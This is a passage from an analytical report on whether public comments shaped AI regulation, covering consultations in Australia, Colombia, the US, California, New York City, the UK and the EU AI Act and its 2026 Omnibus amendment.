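Only three of Colombia's 73 replies came from civil society organisations. That matters more than Aaronson and Moreno's further objection that fewer than 1% of each population replied. The 1% threshold is a poor test because 1% of Australians is more than a quarter of a million people, and no technical consultation draws that many.

The researchers classified the governments on the IAP2 spectrum, adding two levels, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between "consult" and "involve". All three governments reached "acknowledge", and none reached "responsive". The conclusion that policymakers were not really listening is based on this classification.

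Australia is a partial exception. The government's interim response listed public concerns and matched them to measures. After some submissions urged specialised oversight, the government set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards and promised to explore a permanent one. It also responded to particular submissions, including those of the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno describe these steps and accept that officials explained how feedback had influenced the group's creation. They still do not classify Australia as "responsive", because they think no government really took the comments and changed its policy. This is defensible, since the group could only advise and stopped work on 30 September 2024, but it hides a real difference between Australia and the other two countries. However, a government facing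 Robodebt might have appointed experts without being asked, and nobody has traced the decision.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. That was enough time to read the 73 replies, so the speed alone doesn't show that the ministry ignored them. It is more telling that the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and identified no changes made because of the consultation. When the researchers asked, the ministry replied that its staff had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions on four subjects, including the roadmap's objectives, but it did not identify any altered passage. The ministry had also consulted academics and industry leaders before it published the draft, so they may already have shaped it.

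In the American case, the NTIA said in its report that it had sought comments but did not show how they had influenced it. Many of the anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. Coding official replies cannot show whether the report's recommendations matched their wishes, and an official may take an idea from a submission without mentioning its source. Aaronson and Moreno therefore have good evidence that governments told commenters too little about what happened to their views, but weaker evidence that the comments had no effect.

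### A voluntary reply in California

A government can publish such an account without being forced to. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three leaders of universities and research institutes to advise the state on governing generative AI. They released a draft in March 2025 and invited feedback through a form. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final version, has a chapter on how the team used more than 60 submissions. It covers clarifications, substantive criticisms, questions for later research and, separately, changes to the report. Commenters can compare the two versions and read the team's own explanation, which nobody in Colombia could do.

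Even so, the feedback came late and its scope was limited. The team asked for wider comment only after experts had reviewed the draft, and nearly all of the 24 reviewers named in the report worked at universities or research centres. Bommasani and colleagues also left out AI's effects on labour and the environmental impact of data centres, because they understood the governor's request to be mainly about the most capable models. A union worried about job losses could therefore have made a strong submission without finding any relevant passage to amend. The report argued neither for nor against any bill, so changing its text did not directly change the law.

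### The duty to answer

American agencies writing binding rules have less choice about replying to comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that courts created this duty, which the text of the Administrative Procedure Act does not state. In the 1970s, they began to treat silence on an important comment as a sign that a rule was arbitrary. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court went further and described responding to "significant" comments as a procedural requirement of the Act. If an agency ignores such a comment, someone harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike the rule down.

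Courts usually call a comment significant if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies need not answer comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long document. Courts can disagree about whether a comment is significant. When the Treasury wrote a tax rule on donating land rights for conservation, the New York Land Conservancy warned that one provision might deter donors. One appeals court held that the Treasury had answered too briefly, while another held that the same comment was too general to need an answer. An affected group has a stronger claim to an answer if it names the provision, says what will go wrong and explains why.

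In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the duty to respond to comments led the Supreme Court to suspend an EPA plan to cut air pollution. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but legal disputes reduced it to 12. Industry commenters had objected that a smaller plan might not be worth its cost, and the Court found that the agency had probably failed to give a reasoned reply. Four dissenting justices found only one comment in the enormous record that raised the point, and they thought it was ambiguous.

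A single comment could thus halt a national rule, but the winners were industries and states with lawyers ready to sue. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent huge submissions apparently meant for "packing the record" before a lawsuit. The leverage view might therefore explain the first result, Yackee and Yackee's, since officials may listen to business because it can take them to court. Handling comments also takes a lot of public resources. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* gives the example of an air-quality standard for which the EPA took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number.

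Agencies do not have to show that comments could have changed their minds. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), two departments had put a rule into force, invited comments afterwards and then adopted it without changes. A lower court objected that they had not considered the comments with an open mind, but the Supreme Court rejected that test and upheld the rule.

The duty to respond to comments applies when an agency issues a rule. The NTIA's report to the White House bound nobody, so commenters it ignored had no rule to challenge. The California report also bound nobody, and its writers answered their critics by choice. The base rate from American rulemaking therefore probably overstates how often advisory calls on AI lead to changes. Officials drafting the American rules knew that a judge might read their replies, and they still made no change in response to most of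 the commenters' requests.

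## Comment records in California, New York City and the United Kingdom

California, New York City and the British government have each sought public comment on a proposed AI rule and published enough to compare the text before and after the comments. California and New York City adopted binding rules, while the British government abandoned its proposal without replacing it.

### California's rules on automated decisions

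The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which voters created in 2020, writes the rules under the state's consumer privacy law. Its duties include regulating people's rights to learn about, and opt out of, businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT). The people affected include job applicants, employees, tenants and borrowers.

The agency circulated drafts for months before formally proposing rules. One from March 2024, summarised in the AI law database AGORA as *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, already covered both significant decisions about consumers and "extensive profiling". The CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (July 2024) defined automated decisionmaking technology as technology that processes personal information to execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it.

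The CPPA began formal rulemaking on 22 November 2024. It held two online hearings and extended the comment period to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. On 9 May it published a narrower text and took comments on it until 2 June. It then decided against further substantive changes, and its board adopted the rules on 24 July, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

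The table compares the proposed text with the final one. The left-hand column draws on the agency's documents and on *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a guide to the November proposal by the law firm Kegler Brown. The final definition comes from Wilson (2025), the same firm's guide to the adopted rules.

| | Proposed, November 2024 | Adopted, July 2025 |
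| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology covered | Executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Uses that trigger notice, access and opt-out rights | Significant decisions, extensive profiling, training | Significant decisions |
| Profiling of workers, applicants and students | Counted as extensive profiling | Risk assessment only, if the business systematically observes them |
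| Checks that physical or biological profiling works and does not discriminate | Required | Not required |

The first row matters most. Suppose a warehouse uses software to score workers for dismissal, and a manager who understands the scores and can reject them signs off on each case. Under the proposal, the business would have owed those workers a notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out if the score was a key factor in the manager's decision. The final rule covers only technology that substantially replaces a human, meaning that the business acts on its output without real human involvement, so the business owes these workers neither a notice nor an opt-out.

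Business groups had asked for changes of this kind. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, objected that the draft exceeded the agency's legal powers, conflicted with existing rights and exemptions, and would cost too much. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, made a milder request in *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking*. It asked the agency to clarify "substantially facilitate" so that the rules would focus on the riskiest uses. The agency went further and removed the phrase.

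Privacy and civil liberties groups also submitted comments. ACLU California Action's *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2025), filed jointly with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups, addressed the first draft. After the May text appeared, such groups tried to restore what the agency had cut. Consumer Reports (2025) said the new definition left many Californians unprotected. It asked the agency to restore the checks on physical and biological profiling, the opt-out from behavioural advertising, and the reminder that people may ask for information after an adverse decision. It also asked the agency to remove trade secret protections from the notices businesses must give. The agency granted none of these requests.

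Companies did no better in the second round. According to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that considered the rules watered down, the agency received 575 pages of comments from 70 entities and told its board that no more changes were necessary. In the CPPA (2025) file of June comments, the Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game makers, welcomed "significant improvements" and asked for more on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. Other commenters called the key definitions overly broad, but the agency disagreed in its *FSOR Appendix B*. A researcher who measured preference attainment only between May and July would score every participant at zero and conclude that the agency was even-handed. Measuring from November 2024 shows a large gain for business groups and a large loss for consumer groups, in line with Yackee and Yackee's finding on federal rules.

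It is less certain how much of the gain came from the comments. The agency said only that it had acted in response to "public comments and further consideration". According to Consumer Watchdog, the agency explained that the narrower rules were simpler and would cost businesses less, but an agency may want to lower costs without being asked. Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to the agency in April 2025, shortly before it issued the narrower text, to warn of unintended consequences and high costs. He appoints some of the board's members, including its chair, so his letter carries more weight than any comment.

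Fear of litigation may explain some of the cuts. One commenter in the February file published by the CPPA (2025) pointed out that a California regulation is invalid if it conflicts with the statute behind it. That could explain why the agency removed its references to artificial intelligence, deepfakes and generative models, none of which appear in the passage of the statute the commenter quoted. But the same passage expressly lets the agency regulate ADMT "including profiling", so cost or political pressure is a better explanation than legal doubt for dropping extensive profiling.

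The result for workers was mixed. Unions wanted strong workplace provisions, and hiring, contracting and pay still count as significant decisions that give people rights. A business must also assess the risks before it uses automated processing based on systematic observation of its staff or applicants. But the agency deleted the requirement that businesses identify how they would test such systems and train the people using them. Under the final text, businesses may consider doing so.

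The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, 2025), but businesses already using ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and the first risk assessments are due by the end of 2027. As of December 2026, therefore, nobody can yet say how many Californians the narrower definition has left without an opt-out.

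### New York City's rules on hiring software

In New York City, the city council had already written the definition, and the argument was over how an agency would interpret it. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion without an independent bias audit, a published summary of the results and notice to candidates. The law covers software built with machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that issues a score, classification or recommendation "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, 2023).

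New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules in September 2022 and held a hearing in November. It proposed a revised version in December and held a second hearing in January 2023. The revised version drew 175 pages of written comments and 40 minutes of testimony, almost as much as the first, according to JD Supra (2023). The department said that comments from the January hearing had led to changes in the final rule, according to CIO Dive. It issued the final rule on 6 April and began enforcing it on 5 July.

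The law's reach depended mostly on the words "substantially assist". According to Perkins Coie's summary of the final rule, the department limits them to three situations: the employer relies only on the software's output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, including by a person. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight is outside all three, even if it rejects thousands of applicants because of their scores.

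This test was already in the first proposal, before anyone had commented. The September version also covered output used to "modify" a conclusion, but the final rule dropped that word. A tool that only slightly changes a recruiter's ranking is therefore harder to bring within the rule than under the original text.

The department, however, broadened another part of the definition. The December proposal counted software as machine learning or a similar technique only if, among other conditions, its developers had refined its inputs and parameters through cross-validation or with training and testing data. The final rule dropped that condition. National Law Review's *NYC DCWP Adopts Rules to Implement Law Governing Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) lists this change first among its highlights, as an expansion of the law's scope. JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and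 Identifies New Enforcement Date* describes the final amendments overall as modest, which is more accurate, because an employer could still avoid an audit by giving the software's score no more weight than another factor.

Applicants and their advocates gained something from the second round, but the department may have had its own reasons for the change. The council had written "data analytics" and "statistical modeling" into the law, and many simple statistical tools never go through cross-validation, so the city's lawyers could have concluded on their own that the cross-validation condition contradicted the statute. Advocates lost on the larger question, and Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, complained to the *New York Times* in May 2023 that a potentially landmark law had been watered down.

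Later research suggests that the weight test has made it hard to tell whether employers are following the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software falls within the definition, and one that decides it does not has nothing to publish. An outsider cannot tell such an employer from one that is ignoring the law.

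In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the New York City department enforcing the rule had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Weak enforcement explains some of that gap. Better inspections would help with that, but they wouldn't help applicants whose employers use the software in ways the rule doesn't cover.

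### Copyright and AI training in the United Kingdom

British creators had much more public support than hiring applicants in New York. UK copyright law has an exception for data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, but only for non-commercial research. Companies that copy works in the UK to train commercial AI models generally need a licence. On 17 December 2024 the government asked the public to choose between four policies: leave the law alone, strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in every case, allow data mining for any purpose, or allow it unless the rights holder opts out. The government said it preferred the opt-out, combined with transparency about training data.

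The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses. According to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 81% of respondents favoured requiring licences in all cases, 10% favoured no change, and 3% favoured the government's preferred option, a copyright exception with an opt-out. Very few wanted an exception without an opt-out. An earlier count in the government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) put support for licences at 88%, but excluded some 1,400 emailed responses.

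These percentages describe the people who replied, most of whom were creators or worked in the creative industries. Over 3,000 replies, just under a third of the total, followed templates distributed by organisations or individuals. Even if all of these replies backed licences and were excluded, support among the remaining respondents would still be above 70%. The government promised that a person would read every response without using AI, and about 80 officials shared the work. That is more attention than American agencies usually give to mass comment campaigns.

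Creators objected to the opt-out on practical grounds and on principle. In one widely used template, they warned that small creators were the least likely to reserve their rights and the most exposed to competition from models trained on their work. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for writers, illustrators, photographers and others, said that opting out large numbers of works one by one would be impossible. UK Music, which represents the music industry, said that the proposal reversed the copyright principle that a user must obtain consent and never assume it.

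Many AI developers did not want the opt-out either. Several makers of large models argued that if opting out were easy, too many rights holders would do it for the exception to be of much use. OpenAI feared that every new training run would need another legal review to find newly reserved works. But Google backed a modified version, and techUK, a trade association, said some members regarded the opt-out as the minimum needed to compete. The government had meant the proposal as a compromise, but both sides found fault with it.

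The government retreated in stages over ten months:

- **May 2025:** CMU (2025), a music trade publication, reported on 6 May that government sources no longer called the opt-out the preferred option, although officials were still working through the responses. On 22 May Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the House of Commons that he regretted naming a preference. He had thought the opt-out could bring the two sides together and now accepted that it could not, as Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records.
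- **January 2026:** Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, called the stated preference a "mistake", and Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, spoke of a "genuine reset moment", according to Out-Law News' *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’*.
- **March 2026:** The government's report formally dropped the opt-out as its preference, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and the pace of change in AI and in other countries' laws. It proposed no reform of the law on AI training.

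### Comments against campaign

Creators also campaigned outside the consultation. Publishers' trade bodies had lobbied ministers for two years, sent open letters signed by well-known artists and, in the last days of the consultation, run a press campaign called "Make it Fair", according to The Media Leader's *Publishers welcome government walk back on opt-out copyright exception for AI companies*. In Parliament, members of the House of Lords tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had nothing to do with copyright, to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. The Commons had already removed similar amendments twice when Kyle spoke against a third on 22 May.

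City AM's *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash* credits the reversal to months of criticism from the creative sector. The dates support that, because ministers had started to back away by early May 2025, when officials were far from finished with the replies. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) likewise treats the March 2026 announcement as confirming what Kyle's allies had made known ten months earlier. Officials could have tallied the online multiple-choice answers almost at once, so ministers may have known about the 3%, but they would also have known about the newspapers and the Lords.

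The campaign also led to the report. To get the bill through, the government accepted a legal duty to assess the economic effects of all four options and publish a report by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026). The creators' allies in Parliament thus secured by statute a reasoned reply like the one courts require from American agencies.

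The comments probably shaped the government's reasons more than its decision. In January 2026 Oliver Ilott, a senior official for AI, described the problems with an opt-out to a Lords committee. It burdens small rights holders, as the creators' template had said. If opting out becomes very simple, everyone withdraws their work and the exception loses its point, as the developers had said. And when a blogger quotes a novel, nothing in the page's data shows that the novelist has opted out. Nandy admitted that the government had not anticipated or fully understood such problems. Ilott attributed some of this understanding to expert working groups. These first met in November 2025, six months after the retreat began, so they cannot have caused it, but they may be why nobody has revived the opt-out.

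Kyle's explanation was that the opt-out satisfied neither side. Ministers might therefore have held out against the creators for longer if developers had united behind the proposal. The 3% figure obscures this possibility because it does not distinguish companies that wanted a wider exception from opponents of any exception.

The campaign had less influence on other parts of the same consultation. Most respondents wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data, and the Lords fought for this too. Disclosure was the creators' clearest positive demand, but they have not won it. In January 2026 Nandy told the committee that the government would legislate on transparency. In March the government promised only to develop best practice that would "inform any future potential legislation". Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose in *Protect creators' rights*, a petition with just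 over 10,000 signatures. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it was still considering whether there was a role for such a duty.

Since 1988, British law has protected computer-generated works that have no human author. The question of whether to keep this protection drew no comparable campaign. Most respondents to it wanted to end the protection, and in March the government proposed to do so, adding that it had seen no evidence of the protection's value. Few people seem to have had much to lose, so this is weak evidence that majorities persuade ministers. It does show that the government was willing to propose changing the law when nobody powerful objected.

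Creators therefore had enough power to block a change but not to obtain one. When reform failed, existing law was already close to what they wanted, so the government could satisfy them by doing nothing. Delivery workers who want a new right to contest an algorithm's decision would still lack that right if a proposal were abandoned.

The result is worth more to some creators than to others. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. The Creators' Rights Alliance reported that few deals brought anything to individual writers and illustrators, and expected the payments to be very small. Nandy similarly spoke of deals that suit the bigger players. The organisations best placed to sell licences ran much of the campaign, though many of the responses came from the people least able to sell them.

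By autumn 2026 it was unclear who in government was in charge of the subject. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee on culture and media, asked in a letter of 13 October which minister was now responsible (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the government would open a consultation, planned for the summer, on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, and what had happened to promised work on labelling and creators' control. She wrote that many in the creative industries had been relieved in March, but that the government had yet to set out what it would do.

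| Case | Demand | Outcome | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, business groups | Narrower definition and scope, lower costs | Largely granted in May 2025; further requests refused | The governor's letter; the agency's own wish to cut costs |
| California, consumer groups | Restore what the May 2025 text had cut | Refused | Businesses' further requests failed too, so the agency may simply have closed the text |
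| New York City, applicants' advocates | Wide coverage of hiring software | One technical condition dropped; the weight test kept | The dropped condition fitted badly with the law's own wording |
| United Kingdom, creators | No opt-out exception; a duty to disclose training data | Opt-out no longer preferred; no duty to disclose | The campaign in Parliament and the press; developers' dislike of the opt-out |

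## Civil society and the text of the EU AI Act, 2020 to 2026

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few uses and puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and education. Some duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and others on deployers, the employers and public authorities that use it. The Commission first consulted on the subject in 2020, and the EU last amended the law in July 2026. Organisations that speak for affected groups never had a vote, but they published their demands several times during this period, so one can compare what they wanted with what the next text contained. They were most successful on civilian uses of AI, where Parliament supported their demands, and least successful on policing and migration, where national governments wanted discretion.

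### From consultation to law

The White Paper consultation drew 1,216 contributions. Tallberg and colleagues excluded 460 of them, more than a third, because there was too little information to tell whether the sender was a company, a union or a private citizen. They analysed 505 from organisations located in the EU or with an office there.

Respondents also submitted 440 position papers, in which they could make demands in their own words. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared 326 of these papers with the Act that the EU adopted in 2024. Lake assigned search terms to themes, so that a sentence containing "dignity", for example, counted towards fundamental rights, and one containing "governance" or "regulation" towards regulatory design. Explicit demands earned more points than descriptions. The points formed a profile of what each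 paper emphasised, and a clustering algorithm sorted the profiles into six groups. NGOs wrote 43.5% of the papers in the rights-oriented group, while companies and business associations wrote about 70% of those in the industry-oriented group. Lake then profiled the White Paper and the Act in the same way and measured how much each group's similarity to the official text changed between the two.

All six groups resembled the Act less than they had resembled the White Paper. The resemblance fell least for the papers on technical governance (standards, certification, risk assessment and transparency), more for the rights-oriented papers, and most for the innovation and industry papers. Lake's explanation is that a law must contain enforceable duties. A demand for human oversight or a ban can go into an article almost unchanged, but a demand that AI serve society or make Europe competitive must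 be narrowed or dropped. Members of the standards committee JTC 21 gave a similar reason for avoiding questions about rights.

Two problems with the search terms weaken this result. The theme that grew most, by a wide margin, had "regulation" among its terms. The Act's articles repeatedly use the phrase "this Regulation", so the theme could have grown for reasons unrelated to the consultation, unless Lake removed the phrase when cleaning the text. The terms also match a subject regardless of the writer's position on it. One of Lake's sample sentences comes from IDEMIA, a biometrics company that wanted citizens to hear about the benefits of facial recognition, and a campaigner's warning about the technology could fall under the same theme. The fall in industry's resemblance therefore does not show that companies lost the argument. They came out of the negotiations with a clause that let providers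 decide for themselves whether some systems were high-risk.

Lake dropped 114 papers because they were too short or not in English, and treated those criteria as neutral. One of them was in German, from ÖGB, the Austrian trade union federation. Companies and Brussels-based groups usually write in English, so the language rule probably removed national unions and small associations more often than professional lobbyists.

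Lake cautions that resemblance does not prove influence, and recommends interviews to find out whether officials deliberately adopted the requests in the papers. Lake also asserts that the pattern had already appeared in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but compared only the White Paper and the final Act, leaving out everything that happened between them, including the work of Parliament and the Council.

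### Parliament against Council

More than 120 human rights and civil society groups raised concerns about the 2021 proposal, according to Pop's *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI*. One gap was that early versions left deployers almost unregulated, as Verfassungsblog (2024) pointed out, although how an organisation uses a system often determines whether it does harm.

Parliament's position of June 2023 addressed many of these concerns. It added banned practices and duties for deployers, and it lengthened the list of high-risk uses. CDT credited "extensive pressure from civil society" for the longer list, particularly the additions on migration, which included border surveillance systems and software that forecasts migratory movements.

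In April 2024, a coalition of campaign groups complained that the high-risk list in the final text left out tools used to predict and curtail migration. The groups had got these tools onto the list in Parliament's version, but lost them in the trilogue, where they had no seat.

Palmiotto (2024) found the same pattern across the Act in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, published in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in 2025. The study used process tracing to follow fundamental rights protection from the Commission's proposal through Parliament and Council to the final text. Protection rose and fell along the way, and the trilogue was the turning point. Parliament compromised often but increased the safeguards overall. The Council had the decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security, which Palmiotto attributes to member states' reluctance to give the EU authority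 over matters they regard as their own. Agence Europe, a trade news service, had followed the Council's position through the summer of 2023 in *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request*, and in December it reported the deal as a "victory" for the Council on security.

This shows which institution changed the text in each area, but not how much of Parliament's position came from the groups. Members of Parliament's civil liberties committee might have written rights safeguards without prompting, and CDT campaigned on the Act, so it is not a neutral judge of how much campaigning mattered. The Council's success is easier to interpret, because interior ministries could make their views known without a consultation, through governments that had votes.

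### The coalition's scorecard

In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a coalition of digital rights, human rights and social justice groups compared the Act's March 2024 text with its own demands. The table lists twelve demands from that review with a grade for each, but the grades are not the coalition's.

| Demand | Final text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
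| Accessibility for people with disabilities | Required of high-risk systems | Granted |
| Public register of high-risk systems in use | Public authorities register their use; private firms need not; police and migration entries stay hidden | Partly |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Included, with no explicit duty to prevent harm | Partly |
| Duty to involve affected people in that assessment | Removed late in the negotiations | Refused |
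| Rights and remedies for affected people | Complaints and explanations, but no right to representation | Partly |
| Same rules for exported systems | Firms may export systems the EU bans | Refused |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Blanket exemption | Refused |
| Full bans on predictive policing, live facial recognition, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Partial bans | Partly |
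| Ban on retrospective facial recognition | Allowed, with safeguards | Refused |
| Equal protection for migrants | Separate and weaker rules | Refused |
| Fixed list deciding which systems are high-risk | Providers may exempt their own systems | Refused |
| Disclosure of environmental impact | Energy reporting for large general-purpose models | Partly |

The coalition got one demand in full, five in part and six not at all. Its preference attainment is therefore 8% if only complete successes count, 29% if partial ones count as half, and 50% if any success counts. The range is wide because five of the six successes were partial. The partial ban on emotion recognition, for example, is hard to score because it applies to employers and schools but not to police and migration authorities, so a worker would call it a success but an asylum seeker would not.

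The scorecard compares the final Act with what the groups wanted. The results look better on some points and worse on another if the Act is compared with the Commission's 2021 proposal instead. The proposal did not address environmental effects and put transparency duties only on providers, so even weak clauses on these subjects were gains. But the proposal also required every system on the high-risk list to meet the high-risk requirements. Parliament and Council left the groups worse off on this point by adding a filter, Article 6(3), that lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so avoid most of the duties. The coalition blamed heavy lobbying by industry. Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, had asked negotiators to return to the Commission's original wording.

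Three of the six refusals concern security or migration, which fits Palmiotto's account. The other three, on exports, the filter and the duty to involve affected people, do not concern the powers of interior ministries, so the Council's attachment to those powers cannot explain them.

The drafters met only one demand in full, the one on accessibility. Unlike other demands, it could be met by referring to existing EU laws, so the drafters didn't have to write new rules. The European Disability Forum, which contributed to the scorecard, still called the result a "partial win".

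The scorecard covers the demands of only some of the people the Act affects. Its named contributors are mostly digital and human rights organisations, and none is a trade union. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner studied the policy and campaign documents of civil society organisations in Brussels and found two camps. Established digital rights groups focused on fundamental rights, while newer groups founded to work on AI focused on its possible threat to humanity's survival. Fenner relates the split to differences in the groups' institutions, organisation and funding. Affected people's own priorities could also help explain it, but if Fenner is right, they are not the whole explanation. A single score for "civil society" would average groups that asked for different laws.

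### The impact assessment clause

The fundamental rights impact assessment is the new clause that the coalition has the strongest claim to have added. Before using certain high-risk systems, deployers must identify the people each system will affect and the harm it could do to them. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of services of general interest, such as hospitals, schools, banks and insurers, according to Social Europe's *The AI Act*.

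Parliament introduced the fundamental rights impact assessment in 2023, adding to the impact assessments that deployers already faced. *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) described it, with a question mark, as one of deployers' heaviest responsibilities. In July 2023 the Council's Spanish presidency asked member states whether they could be flexible on the assessment, and Agence Europe reported that the Council might agree to it if Parliament accepted adjustments. By November its scope was in doubt, and Equinet and ENNHRI urged negotiators to keep private firms in. The December deal kept the assessment but exempted most private firms.

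The coalition wrote that it had "successfully convinced EU institutions" of the need for the assessment. Social Europe also attributed the clause to pressure from civil society and quoted a statement by 16 organisations. The claim is plausible because the clause first appeared in Parliament, the institution the groups had lobbied hardest, and the Council accepted it only after bargaining. But neither account traces the idea from a group's paper to a particular amendment, which would be stronger evidence. Data protection law already included an impact assessment, so a member of Parliament could have extended that model without outside help.

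The assessment the groups obtained was also weaker than the one Parliament had voted for. According to Verfassungsblog, the trilogue substantially narrowed its scope and substance. The coalition objected that the Act requires deployers to list the risks but does not expressly require them to decide whether those risks are acceptable under fundamental rights law or to prevent them where possible. Deployers need only describe what they will do if something goes wrong. Police and migration authorities do not have to publish even a summary.

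The second duty in Parliament's text was the most important one for giving affected groups a seat. It required deployers other than small firms to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, as far as possible, and give them six weeks to respond. According to the coalition, negotiators removed it in the final stages. Recital 96 of the adopted Act contains only a suggestion that deployers "could involve" such people where appropriate, and recitals explain the articles without creating obligations. A benefits agency that buys software to flag claimants for investigation must therefore consider how the software could affect them, but does not have to consult them.

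It is unclear who wanted the duty removed. The negotiators announced their deal on 9 December 2023 but left the legal text to be finished in technical meetings, as Access Now's *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* warned at the time. Outsiders saw the result because a journalist published an 892-page table comparing the drafts, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*. Campaigners therefore had little chance to defend a clause while officials were still writing it.

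Lake's theory that broad claims fall away does not explain this change. The duty named who should take part and set a deadline, so lawyers could have enforced it. The burden it would have placed on deployers is a better explanation. A deployer controls an assessment that it writes alone, but a consultation lets outsiders delay a purchase and put objections on file. Many of the deployers would have been public authorities, which are run by the member states negotiating in the Council. This is an inference, since the coalition does not name who asked for the change.

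### The AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the AI Omnibus, one of a series of proposals that change several laws at once in the name of simplification. Its most urgent part would delay the duties for high-risk systems. These were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

The final law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its negotiation is easier to trace than that of the original Act because the Council of the EU's negotiating paper, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), leaked. The table draws on that paper, SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* and a briefing by EPRS (2026), Parliament's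 research service.

| Issue | Commission | Council, 13 March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public registration of systems whose providers exempt them from the high-risk rules | Delete | Keep, simplified | Keep, simplified | Kept, with less information |
| Start of high-risk duties | Postpone | Postpone to fixed dates | Postpone to the same dates | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |
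| Product laws under the Act's high-risk rules | No transfer proposed | Keep them there | Move all of them out | Only machinery moved |
| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Loosen the test | Restore strict necessity | Rewrite the conditions | Allowed for systems at all risk levels, with safeguards |

The groups stopped, or helped to stop, the first rollback, the Commission's attempt to delete the registration duty. This duty was a safeguard attached to Article 6(3), the filter the groups had failed to prevent. It required providers that exempted their own systems to enter them in a public database and explain why. Nine organisations argued in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that without the entry, even enforcement authorities would not necessarily know which providers had exempted themselves. (EDRi is a network of digital rights groups.) The duty survived, and Lewis Silkin's *Council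 of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) adds that providers must still document their reasoning and show it to authorities on request. But the public entry no longer has to give the reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is available. If a provider exempts software that ranks job applicants, a Spanish applicant could learn from the entry that the software exists, but not whether anyone uses it in Spain.

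The impact assessment also remained, although some companies had pressed for its removal. Deployers may now refer to parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them. ECNL had recommended this, but EDRi and its partners fear that some deployers will treat the data protection assessment as a complete substitute.

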